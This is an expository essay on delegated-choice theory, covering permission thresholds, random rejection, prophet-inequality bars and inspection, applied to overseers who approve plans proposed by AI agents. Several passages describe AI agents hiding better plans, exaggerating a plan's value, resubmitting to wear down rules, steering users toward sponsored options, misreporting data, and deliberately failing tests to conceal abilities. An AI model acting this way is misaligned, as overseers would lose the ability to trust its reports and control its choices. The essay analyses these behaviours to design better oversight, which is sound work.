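In the general model, the principal first commits to a permission set, the projects the agent may carry out. From the projects it has, the agent then carries out the permitted one it likes best. If it has no permitted project, nothing happens. Each project has a payoff $u$ for the agent and a value $v$ that matters only to the principal. The principal's full payoff is $v + \alpha u$, where $\alpha$ is the weight the principal puts on the agent's interests. This weight is 1 for the regulator in the merger example and 0 for an overseer who cares only about the quality of an AI agent's work.

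Armstrong and Vickers prove that the best permission set always has a threshold form. For some function $r$, the principal should approve a project $(u, v)$ if and only if

$$v \ge r(u).$$

The proof relies on the fact that the agent compares its permitted projects only by $u$. Its choices therefore depend on what share of the projects at each level of $u$ the principal permits, not on which ones. If the principal is going to permit 30 percent of the projects that are worth 6 to the agent, it does best to permit the 30 percent with the highest $v$.

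With $\alpha = 0$, the best threshold is above zero for every project the agent values at all, provided the agent sometimes has a choice. A threshold of zero would permit everything that does the principal any good. Raising it slightly for projects at some level of $u$ rules out only projects worth almost nothing to the principal. Some agents whose favourite is now forbidden will turn to another permitted project, which is usually worth a good deal more. The principal should keep raising the threshold until a project exactly on it is worth as much as whatever the agent would do instead, including the possibility that it would do nothing.

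The threshold also rises with $u$ when $\alpha = 0$. The more an agent likes a project, the more projects there are that it likes less and can fall back on if the first is forbidden. Forbidding a project the agent likes very much is therefore more likely to lead it to propose a better one.

Armstrong and Vickers work out a case in which $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and $v$ anywhere from −1 to 1. The number of projects varies at random around an average of $\mu$, following a Poisson distribution. With $\alpha = 0$, the best threshold is

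$$r(u) = \frac{\mu u}{4 + \mu u}.$$

If the agent has two projects on average, the principal should approve a project that the agent likes as much as possible only if its value to the principal is at least 0.33. With ten projects on average, the threshold is 0.71, and it approaches 1, the highest possible value, as the number grows. An agent with many options probably has an excellent one, so the principal risks little by refusing the rest. In the merger version, where $\alpha = 1$, the consumer standard is the best rule for a regulator who wants to maximise the total when there are exactly four possible mergers on average.

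The earlier four-plan example shows the same trade-off. Plans A, B, C and D are worth 4, 7, 9 and −3 to the overseer, and their appeal to the agent is 9, 5, 2 and 10. Suppose the overseer approves any plan whose value reaches a fixed bar.

| Bar | Result if all four plans exist | Regret | Result if only A exists | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 5 | A | 0 |
| 5 | B | 2 | Nothing | 4 |
| 8 | C | 0 | Nothing | 4 |
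| 10 | Nothing | 9 | Nothing | 4 |

Raising the bar from 0 to 5 gains 3 if all four plans exist and loses 4 if only A does. Raising it from 0 to 8 gains 5 in the first case and also loses 4 in the second. If these are the only two possibilities, 8 is a better bar than 0 whenever the chance that all four plans exist is above 4/9. The overseer has to estimate that chance from knowledge of what agents like this one can usually do, because studying plan A won't reveal it.

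A bar that rises with the agent's payoff wastes less value. Under the rule $v \ge 2u$, the agent still submits C when all four plans exist, but the overseer would also accept a plan worth 5 with an appeal of 1, which a flat bar of 8 would reject. Approving such a plan is fairly safe, because the agent would submit it only if it had nothing more appealing that could pass.

### When the agent has to look for plans

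So far the agent has known its projects from the start. Armstrong and Vickers also study an agent that must spend effort to find each one, and in that case the best rule may allow some projects that harm the principal. An agent that expects most of its finds to be rejected may not search at all. Allowing these projects gives it a chance of getting something it likes very much, which keeps it searching, and most of what it finds will be better for the principal than those.

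The calculation uses the same ranges for $u$ and $v$ as before, with $\alpha = 0$ and no cost to the principal from waiting. If each new project costs the agent 0.1, the best threshold falls from 0.81 for a project the agent doesn't value to 0.49 for one it values at 1. If each costs 0.3, the threshold falls from 0.44 to −0.52. The principal would then permit even a project that lowers his payoff by half a unit if the agent values it enough, and his average payoff would still be 0.44. The threshold now falls as $u$ rises because a project with a high $u$ does more to compensate the agent for its search.

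An AI developer may have less need to reward search in this way, since the developer can set how many plans an agent must generate before it submits one. But this doesn't guarantee a good search. An agent trained on approval may generate the required number of plans carelessly if careful plans never get approved.

### Random rejection

A permission set either always allows a project or always forbids it. *A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*, a short note inspired by Armstrong and Vickers's work, shows what the principal can gain by leaving some decisions to chance. An ordinary project, worth 9 to the agent and 10 to the principal, is always available. An excellent one, worth 7 to the agent and 100 to the principal, is available 70 percent of the time.

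If the principal approves everything, the agent always proposes the ordinary project and the principal gets 10. If he bans the ordinary project, the agent proposes the excellent one when it can, and the principal gets 70 on average. If he approves the ordinary project half the time, the agent expects 4.5 from proposing it and 7 from proposing the excellent one, so it still proposes the excellent one whenever it can. When it can't, the principal gets the ordinary project half the time instead of nothing, which raises his average to $70 + 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 71.5$. He could raise the chance of approval to just under 7/9 before the agent began to hide the excellent project, which would bring his average to about 72.3.

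To choose these odds well, the principal had to know how often each project is available. Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, look for a rule that doesn't require this knowledge. They judge a rule by its worst-case regret, the largest regret it could produce across all sets of projects the agent might have. If the rule involves chance, they calculate regret from the principal's average payoff. The agent's payoffs lie between $\underline{u}$ and 1, and in the simplest version the principal's lie between 0 and 1.

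The paper's main example has a moderate project, worth 1 to the agent and 1/2 to the principal, and an ideal project, worth $\underline{u}$ to the agent and 1 to the principal. If the principal approves the moderate project, an agent who has both will propose it, and the principal's regret is 1/2. If he rejects it, it may have been the only project available, and his regret is also 1/2. So without random decisions, no rule can bring his worst-case regret below 1/2, and approving every project worth at least 1/2 to him keeps it at 1/2.

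Random approval can do better if the ideal project is worth something to the agent. Suppose that value, $\underline{u}$, is 1/2, and the principal always approves the ideal project but approves the moderate one only half the time. The agent then expects 1/2 from proposing either project, so it has no reason to hide the ideal one.

Guo and Shmaya's best rule extends this to every possible project. The principal approves top-tier projects, those with a high enough $v$, for certain. He approves any other project with probability $\underline{u}/u$, which falls as the agent's payoff rises. The agent therefore expects exactly $\underline{u}$ from any lower-tier project, however much it likes it, and at least $\underline{u}$ from any top-tier project. The lowest worst-case regret the principal can guarantee, and the cut-off for the top tier, are

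$$R = \frac{1-\underline{u}}{2-\underline{u}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad v \ge 1 - R.$$

With $\underline{u} = 1/2$, the worst-case regret is 1/3 and the top tier begins at 2/3. The principal approves a lower-tier project half the time if it is worth 1 to the agent, and 62.5 percent of the time if it is worth 0.8. He can still lose 1/3 if an agent with several top-tier projects submits one worth 2/3 to him instead of one worth 1. He can also lose almost 1/3 on average if the agent's only project is worth just under 2/3 to him and 1 to the agent, because he rejects it half the time.

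The agent is indifferent at several points, and the result assumes that it then does what suits the principal. Approving lower-tier projects slightly less often would give it a definite reason to submit a top-tier one. But if $\underline{u}$ is 0, the agent may get nothing from the ideal project, so it would submit the moderate one instead if that had any chance of approval. Random rejection then doesn't improve the worst case, which stays at 1/2.

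Companies can create similar incentives without tossing coins. Guo and Shmaya discuss a hypothetical example of project choice from a 1986 survey of twelve large manufacturers. An employee knows several ways to cut a heater's energy costs but can advocate only one. A project costing more than a million dollars needs enthusiastic support from several layers of managers, which is hard to get for something that only cuts costs, so he proposes a small one. The uncertain support makes large projects less likely to be approved, which counteracts employees' tendency to favour them.

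### Why two plans are enough

Now suppose the agent can submit any number of projects, and the principal can choose one or none. Let $\underline{u} = 0$, the case in which random rejection alone was useless. If the agent submits only the moderate project, the principal approves it half the time. If the agent submits both the moderate and the ideal project, the principal tosses a coin to choose between them. Because the ideal project is worth nothing to the agent, the agent expects a payoff of 1/2 either way and is willing to submit both.

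| Projects the agent has | Principal's average payoff | Best available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate only | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Moderate and ideal | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

Letting the agent submit more than one project lowers the principal's worst-case regret from 1/2 to 1/4. When the agent can submit only one, the principal can discourage a self-serving choice only by sometimes rejecting it and getting nothing. If the agent submits both the self-serving project and the principal's ideal one, the principal can choose the ideal project whenever he would otherwise have rejected the proposal. The agent's expected payoff is the same, but the principal no longer wastes half of his opportunities.

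The gain is smaller when the agent's preferences are weaker, because a single-project rule then works fairly well. These figures come from Guo and Shmaya's formulas, with the principal's lowest possible payoff still set at 0.

| Agent's lowest possible payoff ($\underline{u}$) | Worst-case regret, one project | Worst-case regret, several projects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
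| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

In general, the principal first sets the odds of approval for each project submitted alone. When the agent submits several, the principal promises the agent the highest expected payoff that any one of them would have given the agent alone, so the agent never loses by showing one more project. The principal then chooses among the projects at random, using the odds that are best for himself while keeping that promise.

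The four-plan example illustrates this when payoffs can range from 0 to 10. The overseer rejects D because it does harm. With $\underline{u} = 0$, if the agent may submit only one plan, the best rule is an approval threshold of 5, so the agent submits B and regret is 2. If the agent may submit several plans, the overseer approves a plan worth $v$ submitted alone with probability $2.5/(10 - v)$, or with certainty if $v$ is at least 7.5.

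| Plan | Chance of approval alone | Agent's expected payoff alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 3.75 |
| B | 83% | 4.17 |
| C | 100% | 2.00 |

B would give the agent the most, so the overseer promises the agent 4.17. The overseer can best keep that promise by choosing B about 72 percent of the time and C the other 28 percent. The overseer then gets 7.56 on average, compared with 7 under the bar of 5, and average regret falls to 1.44. A bar of 8 would have produced C every time, but it does very badly when the best plan available is worth 7.9.

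The agent needed to submit only B and C. Guo and Shmaya prove that two projects are always enough to reach the lowest worst-case regret. One is the project that would give the agent the most if submitted alone, which determines how much the principal must promise. The other is the principal's favourite. Regret is measured against this favourite, so leaving out the other projects doesn't change the standard. The rule already guarantees that the principal's payoff falls short of the better of any two projects by no more than the worst-case regret. Seeing more projects can raise his payoff for some sets of projects, but it can't lower his worst-case regret.

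Here a single agent reveals the plan it likes less because the rule ensures it loses nothing by doing so, whereas in debate a second agent offers its own plan to win.

### A plan that looks better than it is

All of these results assume that an agent can hide a good project but can't make a poor one look good. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) extends the model to agents that reveal whole sets of technologies, and keeps this assumption on the grounds that technologies are hard to invent but easy to verify. The principal needs to know only as much about a project's prospects as the agent does, not exactly how the project will turn out.

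If an agent submits a faster database query, an AI overseer can run it and compare the results. But to judge a hiring plan or a redesign of a large codebase, the overseer must rely on a forecast, often one based on the agent's own description.

Suppose the agent in the four-plan example can make any plan look up to 4 points better than it is. Plan A, which is worth 4, then appears to the overseer to be worth 8 and passes the bar of 8. Regret is 5, the same as with no bar. An overseer who knew the size of the exaggeration could raise the bar to 12, and the agent would submit C again. But the higher bar would also reject an honestly described plan worth 9.

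*Project selection with partially verifiable information* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) assumes that an agent can understate a project's profit to the principal but can't overstate it. With two projects, the principal's best option is then a simple cut-off rule. Coding agents that claim to have done work they haven't done violate this assumption.

Checking an agent's claims against known facts may not be enough either. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, imagine a risky treatment that works for 40 percent of patients. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. A previously unstudied trait divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent. Everyone in the smaller group benefits, and nobody in the larger one does. An honest AI reports this, and the doctor gains an average of 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI claims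 that the treatment works for two thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller one. Two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the claim matches the known total. The doctor treats the larger group and loses an average of 0.6 per patient.

The proposed remedy is to limit how much the AI can influence. If it can single out only 1 percent of patients in a population where few need treatment, it can cause at most that 1 percent to get the wrong treatment. The limit also reduces how much good the AI can do. A threshold can't provide this protection, because it relies on the value the AI has misreported.

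### Keeping to the rule

The second assumption is that the principal can commit to a rule. A principal who can't commit will choose the best project submitted, whatever rule he announced. The agent then submits only its own favourite, and the principal approves it because it is better than nothing. Guo and Shmaya also consider a principal who can keep a promise to reject a project, but not a promise to choose a worse project when a better one has also been submitted. This principal gains nothing by asking for several projects, and his worst-case regret rises from 1/4 back to 1/2.

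Many users of AI agents would find this hard. In the four-plan example, the overseer sees that C is worth 9 and B only 7, but must choose B about 72 percent of the time. A user who always took C would do better at first, but an agent trained on those choices would learn to submit B alone.

Software makes part of this easier, because a developer can write the rule into a program that draws the random numbers and gives the user no override. However, the rule can change the agent's choice only if the agent responds to it, perhaps because its instructions describe the rule or because it was trained under it. An agent trained elsewhere to prefer plan A may keep submitting A, and a bar of 5 would then only discard a plan worth 4.

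Resubmission is a more serious difficulty, because an AI agent can usually try again easily. Li (2023), in *Full Discretion is Inevitable*, studies a principal who announces a permission set in each round but can't commit to future ones. If the agent submits nothing, the principal begins to suspect that the permitted projects don't exist and considers relaxing the rule, so a patient agent waits. Li proves that if the agent is patient enough, then in the only equilibrium the principal allows everything at the start and the agent takes its favourite project.

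A little patience can be enough. In the four-plan example, the agent values the plans other than D at 2, 5 and 9. By Li's formula, the overseer ends up with plan A whenever the agent values an approval in the next round more than 5/9 as much as an approval now. An agent is far more patient than that if its training reward is the same whether the overseer approves its first submission or its fifth.

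Li shows that the result reverses if the principal is patient and can commit to a schedule, because he can then get nearly the best project every time. He begins by permitting only the most valuable projects and lowers the bar in stages, keeping each stage long enough that the agent would rather submit a good project now than wait for one it prefers. In the four-plan example, each stage has to last 15 rounds if the agent loses 10 percent of a payoff's value with each round of delay, and 150 rounds if it loses 1 percent. An agent that loses nothing by waiting would wait for plan A under any schedule that eventually allowed it. An overseer of AI agents would therefore need to limit the number of submissions or penalize each one, for example by reducing the agent's reward in training.

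Having a fallback plan of their own would also help the overseer. Gan and Li prove that the principal does better, on average, when he has more such options. If the overseer in the four-plan example already had a plan worth 5, they would lose nothing by rejecting A, even if the agent had no other plan.

Asking for the alternatives may sometimes work, even without a rule. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots acting as travel assistants for a site with airline sponsors. Each chatbot saw a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and a comparable one for $500 to $700. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0 percent. For two OpenAI models, it fell from 53.0 percent to zero.

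In this test, the chatbot's instructions already included the hidden alternative, and its price was easy to understand. The chatbots were following a mild hint to favour the sponsors. They had not been trained against users who ask for tables, and such training could teach them to leave out the cheap flight. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points to the same risk in business decisions, where an AI system can steer a manager's choice by selecting which options to show.

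Armstrong and Vickers warn that demanding a fixed number of projects can fail too. A principal who knew that the agent had exactly two projects could insist on seeing both and choose the better one. But a firm with one real merger could invent a second that is slightly worse for everyone. A language model can invent such projects in seconds. Guo and Shmaya suggest raising the odds of approval slightly with each extra project, to give agents a definite reason to reveal everything. With an AI agent, that bonus would also reward invented projects.

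### Not knowing what the agent wants

Random rejection also requires the principal to know how much the agent values each project, since the odds of rejection depend on that value, $u$. A regulator can estimate a merger's profits, but for an AI agent, $u$ stands for whatever training has led it to select for, which nobody may be able to specify. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) makes a similar criticism of classic delegation models, which assume that the principal knows the agent's bias.

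A fixed minimum for $v$ avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on $u$. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a minimum of 1/2 guarantees that regret is at most 1/2, whatever the agent wants. But the overseer gives up the improvement that random rejection can bring.

With $\underline{u} = 1/2$, Guo and Shmaya's rule keeps the overseer's regret to 1/3 or less, but only because it adjusts the odds of approving each lower-tier plan to the agent's payoff from that plan. Suppose the overseer instead assumed, to be safe, that the agent likes every lower-tier plan as much as possible, and so approved each of them half the time. An agent with a top-tier plan would still have no reason to hide it, but an agent with only lower-tier plans would now submit its favourite. If it had one plan worth 1 to itself and nothing to the overseer, and another worth 0.6 to each of them, it would expect 0.5 from the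 first and 0.3 from the second. It would therefore submit the first, and the overseer's regret would be 0.6.

In some other settings, a limit on the agent's bias is enough. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers an agent that always wants a somewhat higher action than the principal does, such as a larger budget. If the principal knows only the largest possible bias, a rule designed for that bias gives the best worst-case guarantee and also protects him against every smaller bias. The principal must still know the direction of the bias. An overseer may be confident that an agent paid by the hour favours longer projects, but may not know whether a language model favours plans that are long, familiar or easy to describe.

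In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) assume that the developer knows neither the AI agent's preferences nor its abilities. An agent can conceal an ability, for example by deliberately failing a test, but can't fake one it lacks. The developer tests the agent and then decides which actions to permit. In a simplified version where more capable agents are also less biased, the developer can do as well as if she knew each agent's abilities and preferences. She gives more freedom to agents that show more ability, so they have no reason to hide it. If more capable agents are more biased, she would want to restrict them more tightly, so they would gain by pretending to be less capable. She then learns nothing useful from the tests, and the best she can do is permit every agent the same actions.

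## Accepting any plan above a fixed bar

Unlike random rejection, a fixed bar doesn't require the overseer to know how much the agent values each plan, but it doesn't guarantee that the overseer gets the best plan. How far the accepted plan falls short of the best one depends on the height of the bar and the plans the agent has.

### Simon's house seller

The case for settling for "good enough" goes back to *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), by the economist Herbert Simon. Economic theory assumed that people list every alternative, value every outcome and choose the best. Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this in a complicated situation. He distinguished the alternatives open to a person from the smaller set that the person considers. Someone who can't survey the full set can still set an aspiration level, which divides satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones, and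 take the first alternative that leads to a satisfactory outcome.

Accepting any plan above a fixed bar can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that there are about $10^{24}$ ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, from the middle of a chess game. By looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best move, he cut the number of variations he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two positions.

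His other example is a person selling a house who regards 15,000 dollars as acceptable. Offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before seeing the next. This is Simon's reply to the objection that a rational seller shouldn't treat 16,000 and 25,000 dollars as equally "satisfactory", since 25,000 is better.

A seller who knows the odds of every future offer can calculate the right acceptance price, which is what the seller would expect to get by refusing today and acting sensibly afterwards. Suppose the seller has three days and receives one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere from 10,000 to 20,000 dollars. On the last day the seller must take whatever is offered, which averages 15,000. On the second day the seller should therefore refuse anything below 15,000. Following that rule yields 16,250 on average, so the acceptance price on the first day is 16,250.

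Simon thought that people rarely know enough to do this. They start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. He suggested that aspirations generally rise when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. A more persistent chooser responds to failure by widening the search instead of lowering the standard.

An overseer with a fixed bar resembles this seller, except that the agent chooses which passing plan the overseer sees.

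### Why a bar secures half the value of the best plan

In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) found that the agent's control over the choice does less damage than one might expect. The agent submits its favourite among the plans that clear the bar. A seller who takes the first offer above a fixed price would accept the same plan if the plans arrived as offers in the agent's order of preference, favourite first. Known results about such sellers therefore apply to the overseer. These results are called prophet inequalities because they compare the seller with a prophet who can see all the offers in advance.

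By accepting any plan above a suitable fixed bar, the overseer gets, on average, at least half the expected value of the best plan available to the agent, regardless of which plans the agent prefers. This holds when the plans' values are independent of one another, no plan is worth less than zero, a rejection is worth zero, and the agent prefers having a plan approved to having none approved. One such bar is set so that the probability that at least one plan exceeds it is one half.

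To prove this, call the bar $\theta$ and the values of the plans $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Write $(x_i - \theta)^+$ for the amount by which plan $i$ exceeds the bar, or zero if it falls short. Let $S$ be the sum of the expected excesses.

1. The best plan can't be worth more than the bar plus its own excess, and its excess is part of the total for all the plans. The expected value of the best plan is therefore at most $\theta + S$.
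2. Half the time, at least one plan clears the bar, the agent submits one that does, and the overseer gets at least $\theta$. This contributes at least $\theta/2$ to the overseer's average.
3. Sometimes plan $i$ is the only one that clears the bar. The agent then has to submit it, and the overseer gets its excess as well. The chance that none of the other plans clears the bar is at least one half, because half the time no plan does. Since the values are independent, this chance is the same however good plan $i$ is. The overseer therefore collects at least half of each plan's expected excess, or $S/2$ in total.
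4. Adding the two parts gives at least $(\theta + S)/2$, which by the first step is at least half the expected value of the best plan.

The agent's taste drops out because the third step counts an excess only when the agent has no choice. (If values come in jumps, no bar may have exactly an even chance of being cleared. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that the overseer can then use the value where the chance crosses one half, and either accept or reject plans exactly at that value, whichever does better.)

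### Ten plans

Suppose an agent has ten plans, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. The best is worth $10/11$, or 0.909, on average. All ten fall below a bar $\theta$ with probability $\theta^{10}$, so there is an even chance that at least one plan clears a bar of about 0.933.

If the agent's taste has nothing to do with the overseer's, the submitted plan is a random one among those that pass. Its average value is halfway between the bar and 1, so the overseer's average is

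$$(1 - \theta^{10}) \cdot \frac{1 + \theta}{2}.$$

The table compares this with an agent that ranks plans exactly as the overseer does and with one that always submits the worst passing plan.

| Bar | Chance that a plan passes | Same taste | Unrelated taste | Opposed taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 0.72 | 96% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
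| 0.85 | 80% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 0.933 | 50% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The bar from the proof does poorly here because it gives the overseer an excellent plan half the time and no plan the other half. Some plan almost always clears a bar of 0.72, and with unrelated taste this bar yields 91 percent of the value of the best plan.

A low bar is nearly useless against an agent with opposed taste, because the agent submits a plan that barely passes. A higher bar limits the damage because the worst plan that passes is not much worse than the best. The best bar against such an agent is about 0.77, which yields 0.78 on average. A bar is a disadvantage even when the agent shares the overseer's taste, because it can then only block plans the overseer would have wanted.

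The overseer can have both the guarantee and the better typical result. Correa, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold Dynamics and Correlated Prophet Inequalities*, note that the guarantee also holds for a bar set at half the expected value of the best option, or anywhere between that and the even-chance bar. In this example, it holds for every bar from 0.45 to 0.93, including 0.72.

### Why the guarantee is only one half

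The guarantee has to cover much less convenient cases than ten evenly spread plans. *Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples* (Rubinstein, Wang and Weinberg, 2019) gives a simple example, about a gambler who sees two offers in turn, that works equally well for an agent. The agent always has an ordinary plan worth 1. One time in a hundred it also has an outstanding plan worth 100, but it prefers the ordinary one.

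If the bar lets the ordinary plan through, the agent always submits it and the overseer gets 1. If the bar blocks it, the overseer gets 100 one time in a hundred, which also averages 1. An overseer who could see both plans would average 1.99. The best bar therefore gets just over half of what that overseer would, and making the outstanding plan rarer and more valuable brings this fraction as close to one half as we like.

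In this case, much of the value lies in rare, outstanding plans, but the agent prefers ordinary ones. With ten evenly spread plans, the agent's preference matters little because any plan that clears a sensible bar is close to the best.

If the agent's preferences are unrelated to the overseer's and the plans' values are continuously distributed, Kleinberg and Kleinberg raise the guarantee from 50 percent to $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent. To achieve this, the overseer sets the bar so that at least one plan clears it 63 percent of the time. If the overseer can also see the agent's payoff and set a higher bar for plans the agent likes more, they raise the guarantee to nearly 75 percent for agents with many plans.

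An overseer of AI agents should therefore ask how much good plans differ in value. In routine bookkeeping, the best way of doing a task may be only slightly better than the tenth best. But in research, one idea in a thousand may be worth more than all the rest, and if the bar is low enough for ordinary work to pass, an agent that prefers ordinary work can ignore that idea.

### What the overseer has to know

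Setting the bar requires knowing the distribution of values and the number of plans the agent considers, but not the agent's payoffs. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how hard the agent searched matters more than knowing how much it likes its proposal. If the agent in the ten-plan example stops after one plan without saying so, a bar of 0.72 yields an average value of 0.24, while approving everything would yield 0.5.

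An overseer who doesn't know the distribution can't guarantee any fixed share of the best plan's value. A bar of 10 rejects every plan if the best is worth 9, and may let through a plan worth only 10 if the best is worth 1,000. Competition between agents can partly make up for the missing knowledge. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, a reading list by Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), describes a model in which several agents each propose a plan and only the winner gains anything. If the agents are alike and know one another's plans, the overseer can secure a fixed share without knowing the distribution.

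It is harder to assume that an AI agent's plans are independent, because they come from the same model and often share a misreading of the task or a good idea. The third step of the proof fails if, for example, every outstanding plan comes with a mediocre variant that also clears the bar, because the outstanding plan is then never the only one to pass.

Correa and colleagues study how much correlation between offers a seller can tolerate. If the offers can depend on one another in any way, no useful guarantee is possible. If they share an unknown amount added to each, a seller using a single threshold is still guaranteed 41 percent of the best offer, as long as the seller takes the last offer when none has passed. If they share an unknown multiplier, no method can guarantee more than $1/n$ of the best of $n$ offers, which the seller could get by picking one at random.

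The discouraging results also apply to an overseer, because any bar corresponds to a rule the seller could have used. The 41 percent figure doesn't automatically apply, because the seller's last offer corresponds to the agent's least favourite plan, which the overseer can't directly ask for.

A multiplier shared by all of a task's plans is a natural way to describe unknown difficulty. Suppose all ten plans for a task are worth between 0 and 1 if the task is hard and between 0 and 100 if it is easy, and only the agent can tell which it is. No plan for a hard task can meet a bar of 72. A bar of 0.72 works for hard tasks, but on an easy one an agent with opposed taste can submit a plan worth about 10 when the best is worth about 91. An overseer who can recognise difficulty can avoid both problems by setting a separate bar for each kind of task.

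### When the value is hard to check

A fixed bar also requires the overseer to know the true value of the submitted plan. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) shows how much is lost without that knowledge. In its model, the overseer can permit or forbid particular options in advance but can't verify what the chosen one is worth. Suppose there are ten options, each with an independent one in ten chance of being worth about 1 and otherwise worth nothing, and the agent always picks the highest-numbered option it is allowed. Whichever options the overseer permits, the agent's choice is worth 0.1 on average. If the overseer could check values, any bar between 0 and 1 would force the agent to submit a good option whenever it had one, and the average would be about 0.65.

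*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a case between these extremes, where the agent can lie about a plan's value but the overseer can pay to inspect any plan. An invented example shows why the agent is still useful. Suppose there are a hundred plans, each with a 1 percent chance of being worth 10 and otherwise worthless, and each inspection costs 1. An overseer working alone would lose on average by inspecting, and approving a plan blindly yields 0.1 on average. But if the overseer inspects only what the agent submits, and the agent submits nothing when it has no good plan, the average is about 5.7 after the inspection cost.

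When inspection is very expensive, approving a promising plan without inspecting it can be better than inspecting it. Neither approach is reliable alone, but if consulting the agent costs nothing, the better of the two always achieves at least a third of the value that the best possible rule could, or half if every plan costs the same to inspect. This is weaker than guaranteeing half the value of the best plan, which no rule can do once inspection is costly.

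The bar and the checking may also need to change over time. In *The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality*, Li and Libgober (2026) consider an agent that finds one project per period, of high or low quality, and wants a project approved, whatever its quality. If checks take few resources and there is plenty of time, the best policy is to accept only high-quality projects until a deadline and then accept anything. Before the deadline, the overseer checks a claim of high quality with a probability that falls over time. An agent caught lying loses all chance of approval. It has more to lose as the deadline approaches, because an honest agent is then close to certain approval, so fewer checks are enough to keep it honest.

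Other conditions change the schedule. If checks take a lot of resources, the overseer begins by rejecting some claims at random and checking none. If there is little time, the probability of checking may rise instead of falling. The declining schedule also requires an agent that takes future approvals into account, and a model handling a single task may not.

### Losses over many decisions

A single shortfall may be small, but shortfalls add up over the thousands of decisions an AI agent can make. With a bar of 0.72 and unrelated taste, the overseer gets 0.83 on average, while the best plan is worth 0.91. Over a thousand decisions, the total loss is about 81, equal to the value of the best plans for 89 tasks.

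The loss grows faster when decisions build on one another. Suppose the values of ten successive decisions multiply, as when each stage of a project scales up the results of the one before. Getting 91 percent of the best value at each stage leaves about 39 percent at the end. An overseer who got only the guaranteed half each time would finish with about 0.1 percent. Settling is therefore easier to defend for a thousand separate bookings than for the successive design decisions of one large system.

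An overseer making many decisions can also learn where to set the bar, as Simon's seller does. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2023) studies an overseer who starts with no knowledge of the distribution and announces a new rule each round. If the agent considers only the current round, the overseer's average loss per round shrinks towards zero. But the paper measures this loss against the best fixed rule, not the best plan. In the ten-plan example, an overseer who learned the ideal bar would still lose 0.08 per decision compared with choosing the best plan.

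An agent that looks ahead can also distort what the overseer learns. It may hide a plan that is good for the overseer but less attractive to itself, so the overseer concludes that such plans are rare. If the agent values future rounds as much as the present one, no learning method can make the average loss shrink to zero. Such an agent would benefit if the overseer followed Simon's rule of lowering one's aspirations when good alternatives seem scarce. Learning becomes possible again if the agent discounts the future and further conditions hold.

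### Competitors who don't settle

In a contest, being slightly worse on average can mean losing most of the time. Suppose two companies compete for a contract, each has an agent with ten plans, and the better plan wins. One company always submits its best plan, while the other accepts any plan above a bar of 0.72 from an agent whose taste is unrelated to its own. The second company's plans are worth 9 percent less on average, but it wins about 30 percent of contests.

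This argument against settling holds only if the competitor can get the best plan. A competitor who only removes the bar gets whatever its agent prefers. If that agent's preferences are also unrelated to its company's aims, its plans are worth 0.5 on average, and the company with the bar wins about 83 percent of the time. Competitors have an advantage when their agents share their aims more closely, or when they can compare several plans accurately. They may also benefit from acting sooner, since a company that checks every plan could have a better one but finish second.

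### A bar that goes out of date

A fixed bar may become too low as the agent improves. Suppose the agent now considers a hundred plans instead of ten. The best plan is then worth 0.99 on average, but a bar of 0.72 yields only 0.86 with unrelated taste and 0.73 with opposed taste. Raising the bar to about 0.95 would bring the unrelated case up to 0.97. At the 0.72 bar with unrelated taste, the overseer would see no sign of the problem in the approved plans, because their average worth would still be 0.86 and almost every task would produce one. With opposed taste, the average approved plan would fall from about 0.80 to 0.73 but still pass.

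Overseers can at least notice a bar that is too high, because plans get rejected. If tasks become harder and no plan is worth more than 0.7, a bar of 0.72 blocks every plan, and someone will probably complain. Overseers who respond only to complaints will therefore tend to correct bars that are too high but not those that are too low.

Keeping the bar current may take little data. Rubinstein and colleagues prove that the overseer can secure half the value of the best plan by taking one past plan from each source and setting the bar at the highest value among them. This works even if an adversary sees all the new values before ordering the plans, so it covers an agent that knows every value before choosing. In the ten-plan example, the method averages about 0.47 with unrelated taste. More batches would let the overseer estimate the distribution and choose a better bar.

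For an AI agent, a developer could collect such a batch by having the current model generate ten plans for a typical task and scoring them. The developer has to repeat this whenever the model or the kind of task changes, because the proof assumes that the old batch and the new plans come from the same distributions. Every plan in the batch needs a score, because an overseer who relies on past submissions learns only about the plans the agent chose to show. Under a bar of 0.72, an agent with opposed taste would have shown mostly plans worth little more than 0.72.

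## When many plans pass: limiting the agent's choice among them

A fixed bar determines which plans the overseer will accept, but the agent still chooses among them. On an open-ended task, thousands of plans may pass. Even if the overseer values them all equally, the agent can pick one that serves some other end.

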